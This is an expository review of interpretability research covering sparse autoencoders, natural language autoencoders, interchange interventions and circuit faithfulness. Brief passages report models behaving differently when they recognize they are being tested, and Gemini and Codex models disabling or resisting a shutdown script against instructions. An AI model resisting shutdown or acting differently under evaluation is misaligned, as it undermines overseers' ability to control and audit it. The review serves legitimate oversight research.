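The SAE classifiers used only the strengths of a few features. Smith and colleagues had expected this to help on new kinds of prompt, because a classifier with fewer features has less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns. A single feature couldn't separate even the training prompts. About 20 features could, and they also worked on unseen prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new kinds. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the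 gap.

The researchers also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructed activations. Compared with probes on the original activations, these scored 0.002 lower on unseen prompts of the familiar kind and 0.048 lower on new kinds of prompt. So the SAE had lost information that hardly mattered for familiar prompts but mattered more for new ones, and a reconstruction score averaged over ordinary text could easily miss this loss.

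Smith and colleagues could not tell why the SAEs fell short. The SAEs may have failed to learn a concept that the model has, or the model may have no single concept of harmful intent.

Smith and colleagues say this result alone would not have changed the team's direction, but other groups had also reported disappointing results when using SAEs for classification, steering and removing knowledge from a model. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, for example, Kantamneni and colleagues could not find a way of adding SAEs to a set of simpler classifiers that consistently improved it. Smith and colleagues argue that if SAEs were a major advance, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they outperform other methods. The team made SAE research a lower priority.

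### The pragmatic view

By December 2025, the team had turned this experience into a general approach, set out in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The paper describes much of the team's 2024 work on SAEs as a tactical mistake. The team had measured progress by how accurately an SAE reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. It could reduce the error, but it couldn't say how small the error needed to be or what a smaller error would make possible.

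The team now recommends starting from a goal that matters for safety and finding a *proxy task*, a measurable task on today's models where success would be real evidence of progress. One example is finding a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model. The team then advises trying the simplest methods before inventing new ones. It would also judge attempts to reverse-engineer a whole model by what they make possible.

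Its main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behavior in these tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, but the model often recognized that it was being tested and behaved accordingly. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The most effective direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features did no better.

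Sometimes the simplest method doesn't involve the model's internals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also describes an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through math problems and sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, it always complied.

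The team still values SAEs for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but recommends other methods when researchers know what they are studying and can build a dataset of examples. By that criterion, SAEs usually suit the search for an unknown goal, because researchers have nothing like the thousands of labelled prompts that the harmful-intent probe needed.

### SAEBench

A broader comparison supports the team's doubts about reconstruction scores. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) evaluated more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight measures. One measure tests whether an experimenter can use SAE features to make a model believe that Paris is in Japan without changing its belief that Parisians speak French. Another tests whether the experimenter can remove a model's knowledge of dangerous biology without damaging its other knowledge.

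Better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably improve results on the other measures. The clearest example was the Matryoshka SAE, which learns nested sets of features, from general to specific. It was slightly worse than other designs at reconstruction but did best on five of the eight measures. Its advantage grew with the size of the SAE.

*Feature absorption* shows how an SAE can score better while describing the model worse. Suppose a model represents a pig as the sum of a "pig" direction and a "mammal" direction. An SAE with a feature for each would need two active features to represent a pig. If its "pig" feature instead points along the sum, it needs only one, and the reconstruction is just as accurate. But the "mammal" feature then doesn't activate on pigs, so someone using it to find mammals would miss them. A feature labelled "deception" could miss cases in the same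 way.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found problems with some of the practical measures. Two of these measures test whether removing a few features removes one concept without affecting others. In some settings, both gave lower scores the longer an SAE had trained. Excluding them reduces the Matryoshka design's wins from five to three.

Chanin also trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs from three random starts each, to see which scores distinguished the four versions. Only 7 of 34 scores did so reliably, and 4 of those 7 measured reconstruction. Reconstruction is evidently easier to measure precisely than usefulness. So when a small improvement in reconstruction seems to bring no practical benefit, the practical test may be too noisy to detect one.

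### Do interpretable features steer better?

People who use SAEs often assume that features with clear meanings are also good for controlling a model. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on 90 SAEs, covering three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity.

The interpretability score measured how well a language model's label for each feature predicted which new texts would activate that feature. For the steering score, the researchers added the feature's direction to the model's activations while it generated text. A judge rated whether the text expressed the concept, followed the instructions and read fluently.

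They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) / (all pairs)

Across all 90 SAEs, τ was 0.298. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE of a pair was therefore also better at steering about 65% of the time, where chance is 50%. Among the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 active features, τ was 0.54, and it tended to fall as the number of active features rose.

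Wang and colleagues then steered only with the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This roughly doubled the steering scores, from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40 out of a possible 2. The percentage improvement was unrelated to interpretability (τ = −0.07), which they interpret as a widening gap between interpretability and usefulness. But this τ compares interpretability with the improvement rather than the final score, and an SAE that steered badly at first had more room to improve. The original τ of 0.298 is therefore better evidence of how interpretability relates to usefulness.

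A weak relationship makes sense because the interpretability score depends on what activates a feature, while the steering score depends on what the feature makes the model do.

### Shortcuts

A tool can succeed at a practical task for the wrong reason. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that only detects explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". Such a detector could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss real deception. The evaluation-awareness experiment has a similar weakness. If the direction that Anthropic's researchers subtracted also carried concepts related to misalignment, subtracting it could have caused some of the bad behavior. Google DeepMind doubts that this happened but considers it important to check.

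The harmful-intent task also contained a shortcut at first. One SAE feature that separated the two classes well responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts included questions, so a classifier could do well by using punctuation. Smith and colleagues removed this and other formatting differences before running the comparison. The SAEs had therefore helped improve the data for the linear probe that later beat them, but the final scores don't reflect this contribution. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could also expose such problems.

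The usual reply is that researchers should keep trying to break their own proxy tasks and test on data unlike the training data. That deals with individual shortcuts, but *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to the incentive. It argues that when interpretability tools have to compete with methods that ignore the model's internals, work survives by beating the baseline, whether or not it produces any understanding. Google DeepMind answers that a proxy task can itself test understanding. A researcher who thinks they know why a model misbehaves can predict which small change to the prompt will stop it, and then try the change.

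### Whether today's successes will last

The Gemini shutdown experiment was a test of that kind, and the prediction was correct. But when the research group Palisade tried the same clarification on some of OpenAI's Codex models, the models still occasionally resisted shutdown. The explanation was good enough to fix Gemini but did not fully apply to other models from the same period, and future models may differ much more.

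Google DeepMind accepts that its proxy tasks are imperfect stand-ins for future systems. It expects the first truly dangerous systems to resemble current language models if they arrive soon, and thinks it is sensible to study the most advanced models available even if they arrive later. One commenter objected that nobody can identify the most important breakthroughs in advance by their practical payoff, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do. It suggests that they set a time limit and then look for a task that confirms the insight.

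The results on models' explanations of themselves may not carry over to models that try to hide their reasoning, either. The models in those experiments had no obvious reason to misrepresent how they decided whether a patient had heart disease. Mayne and colleagues say it is still unknown how explanations from models like these relate to those from a model that is hiding its reasoning. They also warn that an average gain may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

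## Does better reconstruction make a written explanation more accurate?

So far, better reconstruction has made NLA descriptions more informative but not more truthful, and in some small models they became less truthful. Researchers can check this because many of the claims in the descriptions are about the text the model was reading. The activation criterion is a good guide only if descriptions that let the reconstructor rebuild the activation better are also more accurate. This matters to an auditor who suspects a model of hiding its reasoning and has to decide how much of a description to believe.

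### False claims in the original study

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 identify and check the claims its descriptions made about the text. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, 64% of the claims about the general theme passed this check, compared with 28% of those about named people or things and 24% of those about details such as quotations. The false claims were usually related to the subject of the text. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned.

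The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as reconstruction improved, and the quality of the writing declined.

The researchers saw no sign that training replaced false claims with true ones. This was surprising because another of their experiments suggested that true claims help reconstruction more. When the researchers deleted one claim at a time from the descriptions, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, although the results were noisy.

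Šekrst and Geld note that, in the same experiment, deleting a false claim related to the text damaged the reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated one. They argue that a reconstructor responding to truth would treat all false claims alike. It seems to respond instead to how close a claim brings it to the right activation, and true claims bring it closest on average. The wrong Korean chronicle still points the reconstructor toward Korean history. Training doesn't push the verbalizer to remove such a claim unless it can replace it with something more useful.

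Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for their themes. They also trust a claim more when it recurs at several neighboring positions, because recurring claims were more often true.

### Three open models

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (September 2026) reports a more detailed test. The researchers trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B using Anthropic's recipe, and another language model graded the descriptions after every 100 training steps. To measure usefulness, the grader used only the description to answer questions about the source text, its continuation and the model's response. To measure accuracy, it compared each claim in the description with the source text. It also counted writing defects, such as unfinished sentences and contradictions.

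One source text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave three different names, all wrong, including Kristopher Ellis and Tracy Ellzell. The grader marked the names as contradicted by the source and counted their inconsistency as a writing defect.

The researchers combined the two kinds of fault into an index:

index = ½ × (R / R at the start + D / D at the start)

R is the share of claims that the source text contradicts or does not support, and D is the number of writing defects per description. The start is the point at which supervised training ended. The index rose along with FVE as training went on, with a correlation of 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus.

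These correlations are less damning than they look. Any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, and most of the rise in the index came from writing defects, which increased by 0.71 to 1.00 per description, to a final 1.4 to 1.6. The share of unsupported or contradicted claims rose by at most 11 percentage points, to around 80%. This increase is not far from the roughly flat rate in the Claude NLAs. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reported a larger change on Qwen2.5-7B, where the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. None of the three studies found that ordinary NLAs became more accurate as reconstruction improved.

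They did become more informative. The researchers paired similar texts that give opposite answers to a question. "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", for instance, differ on who lent the book. The grader answered the question once from the right text's description and once from the other's:

separation = ln( p(right answer, right description) / p(right answer, other description) )

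A description that mentions only a loan and a book would score zero. The average score rose from 0.6–1.1 nats, depending on the model, to 1.2–2.4 nats within a few hundred steps. Most of this increase came from the grader becoming more confident in the wrong answer when given the other text's description, which we would expect if descriptions had become more specific. When given the right description, its typical confidence in the right answer rose from roughly 60–67% to 68–82%.

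A claim that the source text doesn't support may still be true of the activation. For example, a model might infer a blogger's age from the style of a post. If a description gave that age, the grader would mark it as unsupported. This explanation is less plausible for invented quotations and wrong names.

### What the reconstruction error rewards

Some simple geometry shows how a description can become more informative without earning any reward. NLA training scales every activation h and every reconstruction u to length 1. The squared error is then

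‖h − u‖² = 2 − 2(h·u)

where h·u is the cosine of the angle between them. Many different activations can lead the verbalizer to write the same text z. Let μ(z) be the average of those activations. If the reconstructor answers u whenever it reads z, its average error is 2 − 2(μ(z)·u). This is smallest when u points in the same direction as μ(z), so

lowest possible error given z = 2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

The reward for a text therefore depends only on the length of this average, even with a perfect reconstructor. The average is longer when the activations that fit the text point in more similar directions.

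Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), which we can call right, left, up and down. These average to (0, 0), so the lowest possible error without a description is 2. If the activation is (1, 0), the description "horizontal" is true and rules out half of the possibilities, but right and left still average to (0, 0), so the error stays at 2. The description "right or up" is also true and rules out half of the possibilities, but right and up average to (0.5, 0.5), which has a length of 0.71, so the error drops to 0.59.

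Real activations are unlikely to cancel this neatly, and nobody has measured how much useful information goes unrewarded for this reason. The formula also doesn't account for whether an explanation is true. Suppose a verbalizer writes "his real name is Kristopher Ellis" whenever a text reveals a performer's real name. The activations it describes this way would be similar to each other, so the phrase would help the reconstructor even when the name is false.

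### Trademark or copyright?

True descriptions only narrowly beat subtly falsified ones in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (October 2026), which tested a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The reconstructions explain the narrow margin, since a description was enough to pick out its own activation from those of all 40 conversations in 95% of cases, compared with 2.5% by chance.

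One falsified description changed only the word "trademark" to "copyright". The falsified descriptions still picked out the right activation 94.9% of the time.

Changing one token moved the reconstruction by an average of 1.6 degrees. The reconstruction was already 22 degrees away from the true activation, and the movement was almost perpendicular to that error, so it barely changed the error's size. Making one claim false increased the reconstruction error by only 0.06 degrees. Light paraphrasing that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much, and substituting the description of a different activation increased it by 23.86 degrees.

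The true version nevertheless beat versions with one false claim in 60% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 47% to 73%). When the experimenter swapped words mechanically, without trying to create a false claim, the original won only 48% to 51% of the time. Reconstruction may therefore weakly indicate whether a claim is true. A human reader would find it even harder to use, because this test compared each reconstruction with the real activation.

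The test assumes that the NLA's original description was true. This is doubtful, because *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* reports that 92.6% of the checkable claims from Anthropic's released NLA for the same model were unsupported or contradicted. If a claim was already false, there is no reason to expect it to give a better reconstruction than another falsehood, so such claims would pull the result toward 50%. The small angles do not depend on this assumption.

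Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims one at a time in descriptions from a released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B. Only about 2% of the changes noticeably affected the reconstruction (1.6% to 4.2%, depending on the threshold). This is a lower bound, because a related test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

If specific claims matter so little, the score must come largely from something else, and the end of the description seems to be important. NLA descriptions usually finish with a paragraph about the last token the model read. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* cites earlier work in which removing this paragraph made reconstruction much worse, while removing the other two had almost no effect. An NLA whose training summaries contained only the last paragraph still reached an FVE of 0.67, against 0.70 for a normal one. Even the NLA that started from deliberately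 false summaries usually named the last token correctly, which may partly explain why it reconstructed activations so well.

### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

The best evidence that some of the claims describe information the model uses comes from editing a description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it ended the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

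The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and took the difference between the results, Δ. They then added this direction to the real activation at the line break:

h → h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the steering. At 0.5 or above, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

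Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction did not change the rhyme on Opus 4.6. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" on Claude Haiku 3.5, using an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning. The weaker results on Opus 4.6 may therefore be partly due to the choice of layer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that adding a "mouse" direction might make a model more likely to write "mouse" whether or not it had planned a rhyme. They address this with an experiment in which the edit did not name the new answer. A user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions of one token and added the resulting direction at that token. The model then gave odd numbers much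 more often than when they added a random direction. However, the behavior was fragile and did not seem reproducible through Anthropic's public interface.

Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited state affects the model's choice, but not that this state must be a belief about rewards. The added direction may act like a new instruction that even numbers incur a penalty. The original state could equally represent the task's instructions or be a disposition to give a certain answer, and the edit would have the same effect.

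The method is also limited as a test of truth because any claim that appears in both versions of a description largely cancels when the researchers take the difference. The poem's description referred to lines that were not in the prompt, and the steering could work despite those errors. The experiment therefore supports, at most, the words that the researchers changed. Making the same edit at a position where the model was not planning a rhyme would show whether "mouse" appears anyway. The claim about the rabbit is probably true, but earlier work that found the same planning in Haiku 3.5 by other means is better evidence for it than the reconstruction score.

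### When longer training hurts

In the November 2026 tests by Bazzani and Mossing, longer training improved reconstruction, but the NLAs became worse at identifying a book's period and the method behind a mathematical answer. Earlier versions of the same NLAs had done better on both, so the information was in the activations. In the mathematical test, Qwen3-8B answered without writing out any reasoning, and a judge checked whether the description named a plausible method, such as Vieta's formulas. An auditor who might accept some false claims in exchange for more useful information therefore can't count on longer training to provide it.

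Scores on another of their tests stopped improving after the first 100 rounds. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B a series of 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside the right answer, then one with the square beside a wrong answer. When the model got the last question wrong, they asked it again without the square to find out whether the square had caused the mistake. A judge then tried to determine the same thing from the NLA's description. The square had caused the mistake in 438 questions and had not in another 438. Determining why a model made a mistake is closer to an auditor's problem than the similar test in the original NLA study, which was about what the square meant in the text.

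Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activation may contain little information about what the model would have done without the square. If so, no change to the reward would help. The declining scores are more worrying because the verbalizer seems to have replaced useful information with words that received a higher reward.

A verbalizer can raise its reconstruction score by quoting the text. In a variant that read the activations at 12 consecutive positions, the verbalizer's descriptions repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, without a description, reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the full NLA. So a large part of a good reconstruction score can come from text the auditor already has. However, the copying did not noticeably lower this variant's final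 scores on the other tests.

### Rewarding accurate claims

The obvious remedy is to reward the verbalizer for telling the truth. After 500 rounds of ordinary training, Bazzani and Mossing trained their NLAs for another 50 with an extra term:

reward = −‖h − ĥ‖² + 0.0213 × (s − 5)/4

Here s is the score from 1 to 9 that Claude Opus 4.8 gave each description for accuracy. It compared the description's claims with the text and with several continuations the researchers had sampled. The extra term is small, but it accounted for about half of the variation in reward.

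The share of accurate claims rose substantially. The NLAs got worse at reporting concepts the researchers had injected into the model, but the other scores did not meaningfully decline.

Applying the reward throughout training worked less well, because the descriptions became vague. For example, the ordinary NLA described an "indie music blog in Washington DC", while the NLA trained with the reward throughout described a "music listing involving release or artist context". Vague claims are less likely to be false, but they also give an auditor less information.

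This remedy cannot directly correct the claims that matter most for finding a hidden goal, which are claims about the model's inner state. The judge is given the text but not the model's thoughts, so it neither rewards nor penalizes those claims. Training might make all of the verbalizer's claims more accurate, or only those the judge can check. Bazzani and Mossing's measure of accuracy covers only claims about the text, so it can't show which happens.

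### Rewarding partial information

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* proposes a different reward, which credits descriptions like "horizontal". In this method, *Flow-NLA*, the reconstructor receives the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and has to remove the noise.

In the example with four directions, suppose the true activation is (1, 0) and noise has turned it into (0.55, 0.5). Without a description, right and up are both plausible. With the amount of noise in the researchers' example, the best guess is about (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The description "horizontal" rules out up, and left is too far away to be likely, so the best guess becomes (0.91, 0), with a squared error of about 0.01. The description now greatly improves the guess, though it earned nothing under the old reward.

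The full reward combines results across many noise levels. In this example, the average reward for "horizontal" is about 0.69 nats, the information gained by ruling out two of four equally likely possibilities.

The researchers compared the new reward with the standard one on the same three models:

| Measure | Qwen: standard | Qwen: Flow | Gemma: standard | Gemma: Flow | Apertus: standard | Apertus: Flow |
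|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported or contradicted claims | 83.7% | 71.9% | 77.8% | 60.8% | 81.3% | 72.8% |
| Writing defects per description | 1.63 | 0.99 | 1.38 | 0.89 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy on questions about the text | 79.7% | 80.3% | 84.2% | 83.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |
| Score for predicting the type of response (out of 100) | 74.9 | 72.9 | 82.4 | 84.8 | 73.6 | 69.6 |

Flow-NLA's descriptions were more accurate and better written. They remained about as useful, except that they were somewhat worse for predicting whether Qwen and Apertus would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. Most of the benefit came from preventing the usual decline during training. Well over half of the claims in the descriptions were still unsupported or contradicted.

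The theory explains why the new reward gives credit for partial information, but not why false claims should become less common. Like the old reward, the new one favors anything that helps predict the activation, true or not. The researchers caution that other differences between the training runs limit how confidently one can attribute the improvement to the reward.

### Training the model to be readable

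Dingeto also tried rewarding the verbalizer for claims that the reconstruction depended on. The verbalizer learned to raise the score by merging and rearranging its sentences, but an independent check showed no improvement in the claims themselves. Training the target model to move its activations closer to their reconstructions was worse, because it erased information that a probe could previously read.

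The approach that worked was to train the target model to keep chosen facts easy to read. Dingeto calls it RECAP. It adds small linear predictors to one layer and trains them along with the model:

loss = ordinary language-model loss + w × (prediction loss on the chosen facts)

The number w sets how much the chosen facts matter. In Dingeto's artificial texts, where the true content of every activation is known, new probes could then recover all the chosen facts. The model's ordinary loss rose by only 0.001 nats. New NLAs trained on this model stated nearly all of those facts correctly.

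The results were less complete on Pythia-160M, a small real language model. The chosen facts were whether particular words had appeared in the recent text. When an NLA for the RECAP model named one of these words, it was right 44% of the time, compared with 6% for an NLA on an ordinary version of the model. A separate probe was more reliable, ranking a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% for a probe on the ordinary model.

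Dingeto also tested the probes on deliberately misleading descriptions, replacing true words with the false ones that gave the best reconstruction score. This removed about 87% of the usual penalty for a false claim, so the reconstruction score was almost useless for detecting one. The probe on the RECAP model still ranked the true word above the false one 95% of the time, while the probe on the ordinary model did no better than chance.

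Keeping 64 words readable did not clearly worsen the model's predictions, but keeping 512 readable raised its loss by 0.14 to 0.20 nats. The benefit disappeared within a few hundred steps of further training unless the predictors stayed in place. It also did not extend to words Dingeto had not chosen. Developers looking for an unknown goal could not list it among the facts to keep readable, so RECAP lacks the main advantage of the activation criterion.

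A fact that can be read from a model's activations may also have no effect on what the model does. When Dingeto patched the activations that held the chosen facts, the model's behavior barely changed.

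## Does matching intervention effects show that the mechanism is right?

An explanation that correctly predicts the effects of interventions can still describe the wrong mechanism. Contradictory explanations may make the same predictions, and an intervention may produce an effect unrelated to how the model normally works. Researchers have found the first problem in networks small enough to check exhaustively, and the second in a real language model.

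### 45,000 explanations of one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it could check for "first but not second" and for "second but not first", and output 1 if either is true.

The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could try every *circuit*, meaning every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output. They ran each circuit on its own, and 85 always gave the right answer. For each of these 85, they found an average of 536 ways to label the neurons as logical steps that fit together, or about 45,500 in total.

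Suppose a neuron's activation is the sum of the two inputs, so it is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if we count both 1 and 2 as "on", and AND if we count only 2. The other neurons rule out some of these choices, but many combinations remain.

These labels didn't have to pass an intervention test, so the researchers also ran interchange interventions, which swap values between runs and compare the result with an algorithm's prediction. They tested only two algorithms for XOR. They found 159 ways to assign the algorithms' intermediate results to neurons so that every swap gave the predicted result, including some for each algorithm.

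In further networks, the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 with two neurons per hidden layer to about 3,700 with five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, though the effect leveled off after four functions.

Nobody can list all the circuits in a large model, but the researchers trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, which had only three neurons each. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation did not settle which explanation was right. They suggest that many explanations may be acceptable if the goal is only to predict or control a network.

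### A perfect score on an untrained model

To run an interchange intervention, researchers need a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's intermediate results. They usually restrict this map to a rotation of the activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a result for maps that can be any reversible function. Under a few assumptions, for any network that performs a task and any algorithm for that task, some map matches the two perfectly.

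The proof assumes that different inputs produce different activations, so each activation identifies its input. It also assumes that for every possible answer, some activation makes the later layers give that answer. A complex enough map can then work out the input from the activation, compute the algorithm's intermediate result itself and, after a swap, return an activation that produces the answer the algorithm predicts.

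The researchers tested this on language models that had to name who received something, as in the earlier example of Mary, John and the milk. Their algorithm first checks the order of the names and then picks one. They trained a reversible neural network as the map. An eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training of Pythia-410M, a small open model, even at the start, when the model's weights were random. The model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000. Untrained versions of even smaller models also gave perfect scores.

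With a rotation, the score stayed closer to the model's actual ability, which is a reason to restrict the map. But even the rotation sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so it may have learned part of the task too. Some concepts also seem to be encoded in more complicated ways, and a rotation would miss them. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be.

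Testing on new material helps. The complex map failed when the test prompts used names that were not in its training data. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that researchers can use limited examples to learn one that also works on new examples.

### A patch through an unused pathway

Even with simple maps, an intervention can mislead by putting the model into a state it never normally enters. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input x. It has three hidden numbers, which we can call a, b and c:

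a = x, b = 0, c = x, output = 2b + c

In this network, a has no effect on the output, b is always 0, and c carries the input to the output. The hidden numbers (a, b, c) are (1, 0, 1) for an input of 1 and (5, 0, 5) for an input of 5. Patching c from the second run into the first changes the output from 1 to 5. Patching a or b alone leaves the output at 1.

Suppose an experimenter patches a direction that combines a and b, by copying their sum from the second run and keeping their difference from the first. The sum is 5 and the difference is 1, so a becomes 3 and b becomes 2. The hidden numbers are now (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This looks just like a successful patch of c, but it produces that output only because it transfers part of the change in a to b, which never varies in normal use.

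Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the milk task. They searched for a direction that encodes whether the receiver's name comes first or second, and scored each patch by how much it reduced the model's preference for the right name:

score = 1 − (logit difference after the patch) / (logit difference before)

A score above 100% means that, on average, the model came to prefer the wrong name. The researchers tried one direction in the neurons of an MLP layer and another in the running total that all layers add to. They then removed the part of each direction that could not affect the next step of the computation. For the MLP, that step was the layer's own output. For the running total, it was the three attention heads that contribute most to choosing the name.

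| What the patch replaces | Score in the MLP | Score in the running total |
|---|---|---|
| The direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

If the MLP normally carried the order of the names, replacing its whole activation should have had a large effect too, but it made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The three scores for the running total are similar, as we would expect if the model really uses that direction. The researchers even found an effective direction in the MLP after replacing its weights with random ones.

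### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They had developed the search method that Makelov and colleagues used, and they think such directions reflect how networks represent information.

They also argue that the test rejects good directions. In the copying network, the right direction is clearly c, which is (0, 0, 1). Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains.

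That figure depends on leaving the shortened direction at its new length. If we rescale it to length 1, as patching along a direction normally requires, the output is 5 again. But the misleading direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, because all the directions that matter in the copying network lie along one line. The test therefore can't distinguish good directions from bad ones there. In GPT-2, where the MLP's neurons can affect its output in up to 768 independent directions, the test gave very different results for the two directions.

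Wu and colleagues' stronger objection to the score is that the MLP patch scored 46.7% but changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. A patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25% scores about 50%, even though the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already defended the score in their original paper, arguing that several parts of a model often contribute to the same signal, and that three parts with an effect of about this size would be enough to change the answer.

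When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, swaps in the running total gave the predicted answer 70% of the time, compared with 4% in the MLP. The two teams therefore agree on where the model keeps the order of the names. An unused pathway may be good enough for someone who only wants to steer a model, but an auditor who relies on it could end up examining the wrong part of the model.

### Editing a fact where it isn't stored

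Researchers had used patching to find where a model stores a fact, then edited the weights there to change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) found that the location identified by patching did not predict where editing worked best. Edits could succeed even in layers that did not seem to store the fact, so a successful edit does not confirm that patching found the right location.

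A common kind of edit adds a small correction to the weights of one MLP layer. For instance, when the layer processes "Eiffel Tower", the correction adds a vector to its output that makes the model place the tower in Rome. Makelov and colleagues showed that in a larger version of GPT-2, such an edit is often roughly equivalent to an intervention along one direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention had less than 0.1% of the largest possible effect on the probability of the new answer.

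So the edit can create a new pathway in a layer that had no role in recalling the fact. This suggests that a developer could stop an unwanted behavior without having found its source. The original mechanism would still be there and might take over again on inputs the new pathway doesn't cover.

### How to remove the rest of the model

Researchers usually test a circuit by disabling everything outside it and checking whether the behavior survives. They can disable a part by setting its activation to zero, to its average, or to its value on another prompt. Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, examined three published circuits, including the one for the milk task, and found that small, reasonable changes to the method often changed the faithfulness scores significantly.

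Suppose the logit difference on one prompt is 3, with 2 coming from a circuit and 1 from another part of the model. Across prompts, that other part contributes 0.9 on average, but on some prompts it contributes −1. If we set its contribution to zero, the logit difference falls to 2, which is 67% of the original. If we replace its contribution with the average, the logit difference is 2.9, or 97%. If we use the value from a prompt where it contributes −1, the logit difference is 1, or 33%.

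The score can also exceed 100%. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports circuits for temporarily ambiguous sentences with scores from 0.07 to 3.48. At 3.48, the circuit's preference for one reading was more than three times as strong as the full model's, so the discarded parts must have been reducing that preference. A score therefore depends on both the circuit and the method used to remove the rest of the model, and it means little if the researchers don't report that method.

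Another solution is to train models to handle the removal. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model from Guide Labs that was trained to fill in hidden words, so hiding a word gives it the kind of input it was trained on. Its average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. But this training prepares a model only for the removal of input words, and it doesn't help researchers study existing models trained in the usual way.

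### Three tests of the same features

If one test can't settle whether an explanation is right, researchers can apply several, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) did for SAEs on the milk task in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. For comparison, they built features from known facts about each prompt. The feature for "Mary receives" was the average activation on prompts where Mary receives the item, minus the average over all prompts. Other features represented the giver and the order of the names.

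The tests measured different things:

- **Approximation:** Does the model still prefer the right name when reconstructions replace its activations, and does it lose that preference when only the reconstruction errors remain?
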